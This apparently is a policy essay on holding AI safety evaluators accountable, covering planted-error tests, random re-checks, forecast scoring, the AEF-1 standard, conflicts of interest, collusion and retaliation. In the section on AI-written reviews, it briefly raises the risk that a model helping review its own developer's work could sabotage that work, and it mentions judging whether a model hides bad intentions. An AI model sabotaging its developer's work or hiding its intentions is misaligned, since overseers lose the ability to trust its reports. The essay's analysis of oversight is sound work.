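The most direct way to test reviewers' competence is to give them a document with known mistakes. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published medical trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 BMJ reviewers agreed to take part. *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

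Training helped only briefly. Reviewers who attended a one-day workshop or worked through a self-study package found about three major errors in the second paper, and untrained reviewers found about two. Six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) gives similar figures, but they come from a single trial that appears to be this one, so they add no independent support.

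The reviewers may have been able to catch more errors than they did, because they knew they were in a study, worked unpaid, and in some cases may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But that last explanation doesn't apply to the reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and fewer than 40% of them noticed that the trial had assigned its patients in a biased way, which was the error that reviewers caught most often.

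Safety reviewers spend weeks or months on a plan, so they should do better than people who give a paper an evening. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them. An organiser could run one as follows:

1. Take an old or unpublished safety plan, with the developer's permission, or write one for an invented company. Reviewers would recognise a famous plan, just as some BMJ reviewers traced the disguised papers to the originals.
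2. Insert flaws of different kinds. One might be a score that contradicts an appendix, another a conclusion that does not follow from the test, and a third a missing statement about which tools the model could use.
3. Give the plan to each review team with the same time and access to staff as in a real review.
4. Publish what each team found and missed, and retire the plan.

The planted flaws should include omissions, because a team that knows they will all be altered numbers can prepare for that. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* similarly suggests using test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers spot problems.

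An organiser could also plant one or two errors in a live review to check that reviewers are paying attention. This is riskier, because a planted error could influence a real decision. The organiser would have to give a third party a sealed list of the errors beforehand and reveal the errors before the reviewers finalised their verdict. The list would also stop a developer from claiming that a real falsehood had been planted.

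### Second readers and random re-checks

If reviewers work separately and each finds 30% of a plan's flaws, two would find 51% between them, and it would take seven to find 90%. These figures assume that every flaw is equally hard to see, and shared blind spots make the gain from adding reviewers smaller.

Two separate reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team lists ten material flaws and the second lists eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, then its eight are 40% of a total of about 20. The teams listed 14 between them, so about six remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same flaws, and it is meaningless if they compare notes before they finish.

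Random re-checks, which exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat, cost much less than a second full review. Suppose a reviewer says they verified 100 factual claims but skipped ten. A second person who looks for evidence of the checks behind 20 claims chosen at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten. This only works if the reviewer keeps a record of each check. Re-checks measure effort well, but they can't show whether the reviewer drew the right conclusion from the facts.

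The reviewer must not know in advance which claims someone will re-check. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of each large accounting firm's audits. Staff at KPMG, one of those firms, obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect and improved the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

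### Scoring reviewers' predictions

A reviewer who makes testable predictions builds a record that others can score. One such score is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability the reviewer gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1) if it happens and 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) if it doesn't.

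The table shows average scores for three reviewers who each make ten predictions.

| Probability given each time | Score if nine come true | Score if six come true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A reviewer who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and their forecasts are useless. Confidence improves the score only if the facts justify it, so hedging and overconfidence both show up in the record. Luck still matters when there are few predictions. If ten independent events each have a 90% chance of happening, a reviewer who forecasts 90% for each still has about a 7% chance of scoring worse than one who forecasts 60%.

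Catastrophes provide almost no data of this kind. Suppose one reviewer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a developer's models at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99% chance. If those ten years pass without one, a reader who initially thought the reviewers equally likely to be right should favour the second by only 52% to 48%. Favouring the second by ten to one would take about 250 years without a catastrophe, or one such year across 250 similar developers. Scoring these forecasts would also reward complacency, because each year without a catastrophe gives the reviewer with the lower estimate a slightly better Brier score.

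Reviewers should therefore predict things that people can check within months. They could give a probability that the model's score will rise above a danger threshold when another team repeats a test with web search, or that outsiders will defeat a safeguard within 90 days of release. The organiser should choose the questions, or reviewers will pick easy ones. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Verdicts on such claims would be much easier to score later than a general statement that risk is low.

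### Standards, licences and liability

AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for independent outside evaluations of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the forum. METR and SecureBio have also begun using the standard.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found large gaps in the checklist's rules on conflicts of interest. Evaluators state whether their staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. They can truthfully answer no for someone who left the company last month or has an offer to join it next month. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR mentioned the talks in its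 disclosures, but nothing in the checklist prompted it to. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 also prohibits the developer under review from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly rule out control by a rival. This could soon matter because Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines, under which a member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote.

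A few more questions would easily close these gaps. A harder problem is that evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's record suggests that such a body would find many serious failures. In 46% of the audits it examined in its 2023 inspections, at least one failure left the auditor without sufficient evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, but these auditors were licensed professionals applying long-established rules.

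The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would reduce their dependence on developers, but the body could also deny both accreditation and funding to a reviewer it disliked, so someone outside it should hear appeals.

Any inspector needs a standard of good work, and the existing ones don't cover the hardest part of the job, which is interpreting results. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments' AI institutes and offices, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to compare automated grading with human judgement on a sample. But it covers only automated tests and excludes the interpretation of results, which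 most of METR's disagreements with Anthropic have been about.

This gap also complicates liability. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", which would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. A court could apply the best-practice condition to a leaked file or an invented interview, but it would struggle to decide whether a reviewer had followed best practice in judging that a model was unlikely to hide bad intentions.

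Unlimited liability would be worse. Damages for a catastrophe would far exceed what any reviewer could pay, so beyond a certain sum, the threat of larger damages wouldn't make reviewers more careful. But it would give them a reason to avoid firm conclusions or refuse to review the most dangerous models. Reviewers should be liable for lying about what they checked, for gross carelessness and for leaking secrets, but not for an honest verdict that turns out to be wrong.

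### Collusion among reviewers

In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described collusion rings at computer science conferences. Members told each other which papers they had submitted, asked to review each other's papers without declaring the connection, and gave them good reviews. Some also pressed other reviewers to raise their scores. The conferences made this easier by letting reviewers bid for the papers they wanted.

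One defence is to assign papers to reviewers partly at random. Steven Jecmen and colleagues showed in 2020, using data from a machine learning conference, that organisers could cap any reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper at 50% while keeping more than 90% of the match between reviewers' expertise and papers.

Safety reviewers could collude without any secret agreement. If two organisations regularly re-check each other's work, each has a reason to go easy on the other. Assigning re-checks by lottery would help much less than it does at a conference, where there are many more reviewers to draw from. With 20 organisations, including the one being re-checked, the chance of drawing a particular partner is about 5%, but with three it is 50%. Some re-checks should go to people outside the field, such as financial auditors or nuclear safety engineers, who don't expect the reviewer to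 check their work in return.

### Reviews written by AI

Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several recent AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that some reviewers used AI to save effort. Models have improved a lot since then, so an AI-written review may now be good, but a reviewer who signs one without checking it has made no judgement of their own that they could defend.

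AI can also make separate reviews less independent. If two teams give the same plan to the same model, they may get the same list of flaws and the same omissions. The estimate of what both teams missed would then be much too low.

Another problem arises when the model under review helps with the review, as Anthropic's models did for METR in November. That may be the only practical option when the evidence can't leave the company. But a model's own analysis is weak evidence that it wouldn't sabotage its developer's work. Reviewers should disclose which models they used and for what, and check a random sample of the output by hand or with another company's model.

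Banning reviewers from using AI would lose some benefits. In a randomised trial at a large AI conference in 2025, an AI system commented on about 20,000 reviews, pointing out vague or mistaken criticisms. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Safety reviewers could similarly ask a model to look for flaws in their draft verdicts, then decide for themselves which objections are right. Organisers could also test models with planted errors far more often than they could test people.

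### When reviewers are punished for unwelcome findings

Tools for disciplining careless reviewers can also hurt honest ones. In 2023 a Harvard professor sued the university and three academics who had published evidence of manipulated data in her papers, demanding $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims in 2024. By then supporters had raised more than $300,000 for the three academics' legal costs. A small reviewer without such support might have withdrawn its findings.

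A company can also cut off access. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. It said their software broke its privacy rules, and it cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the agreement did not require Facebook to close the accounts. An AI company could likewise cite security as its reason for removing a reviewer who criticizes it, and outsiders would find this hard to check.

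The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, calls for developers to shield evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits. It also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report and for evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board. The letter protects "reasonable evaluation methods", but a developer that dislikes a finding will probably call the method unreasonable, so someone outside the company would have to judge whether it is.

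Existing law gives reviewers patchy protection from lawsuits. Most American states let a court quickly dismiss a meritless lawsuit over speech on a public issue, and whoever brought it often has to pay the legal costs. England's Defamation Act 2013 protects honest statements in peer-reviewed scientific journals, but a safety review on the reviewer's own website would probably not qualify.

No law stops a developer from declining to invite a reviewer back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this either. Contracts could make this harder by granting access for two years, letting the developer end it early only for listed reasons, and requiring both sides to announce it publicly. An insurance fund shared by several reviewers could pay for lawyers.

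Public criticism of reviewers needs different treatment, because much of it is legitimate. Bak-Coleman's article is harsh, but it quotes the rules it attacks and gives examples that anyone can check. A reviewer should answer such criticism as a developer should answer a material criticism of its plan. Reviewers need not reply to threats and personal abuse, which their employers should deal with.

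### Which tools suit a pool of only a few organisations?

The threat of withdrawing a licence is weakest when there are few reviewers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies in 2002 after a court convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Its collapse left four large accounting firms instead of five, which would make it harder for regulators to close another. If only three organisations could review a frontier developer, withdrawing one's licence would remove a third of the reviewers, and all three would know this was unlikely. An inspector could more credibly threaten smaller penalties, such as publishing its findings, making the organisation repeat part of a review at its own expense, or barring one person from leading reviews for a year.

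Rankings based on forecasts also need more data than a few organisations can produce. Each organisation could still use its own forecasting record over several years to check whether it tends to be overconfident.

Planted errors, random re-checks and published reviews work even with only one reviewer, so they should come first. An organiser should start with re-checks, which can begin as soon as reviewers keep a log. Second readers are worth adding for the steps that matter most to a verdict, and they can come from other safety-critical industries instead of the same few organisations.
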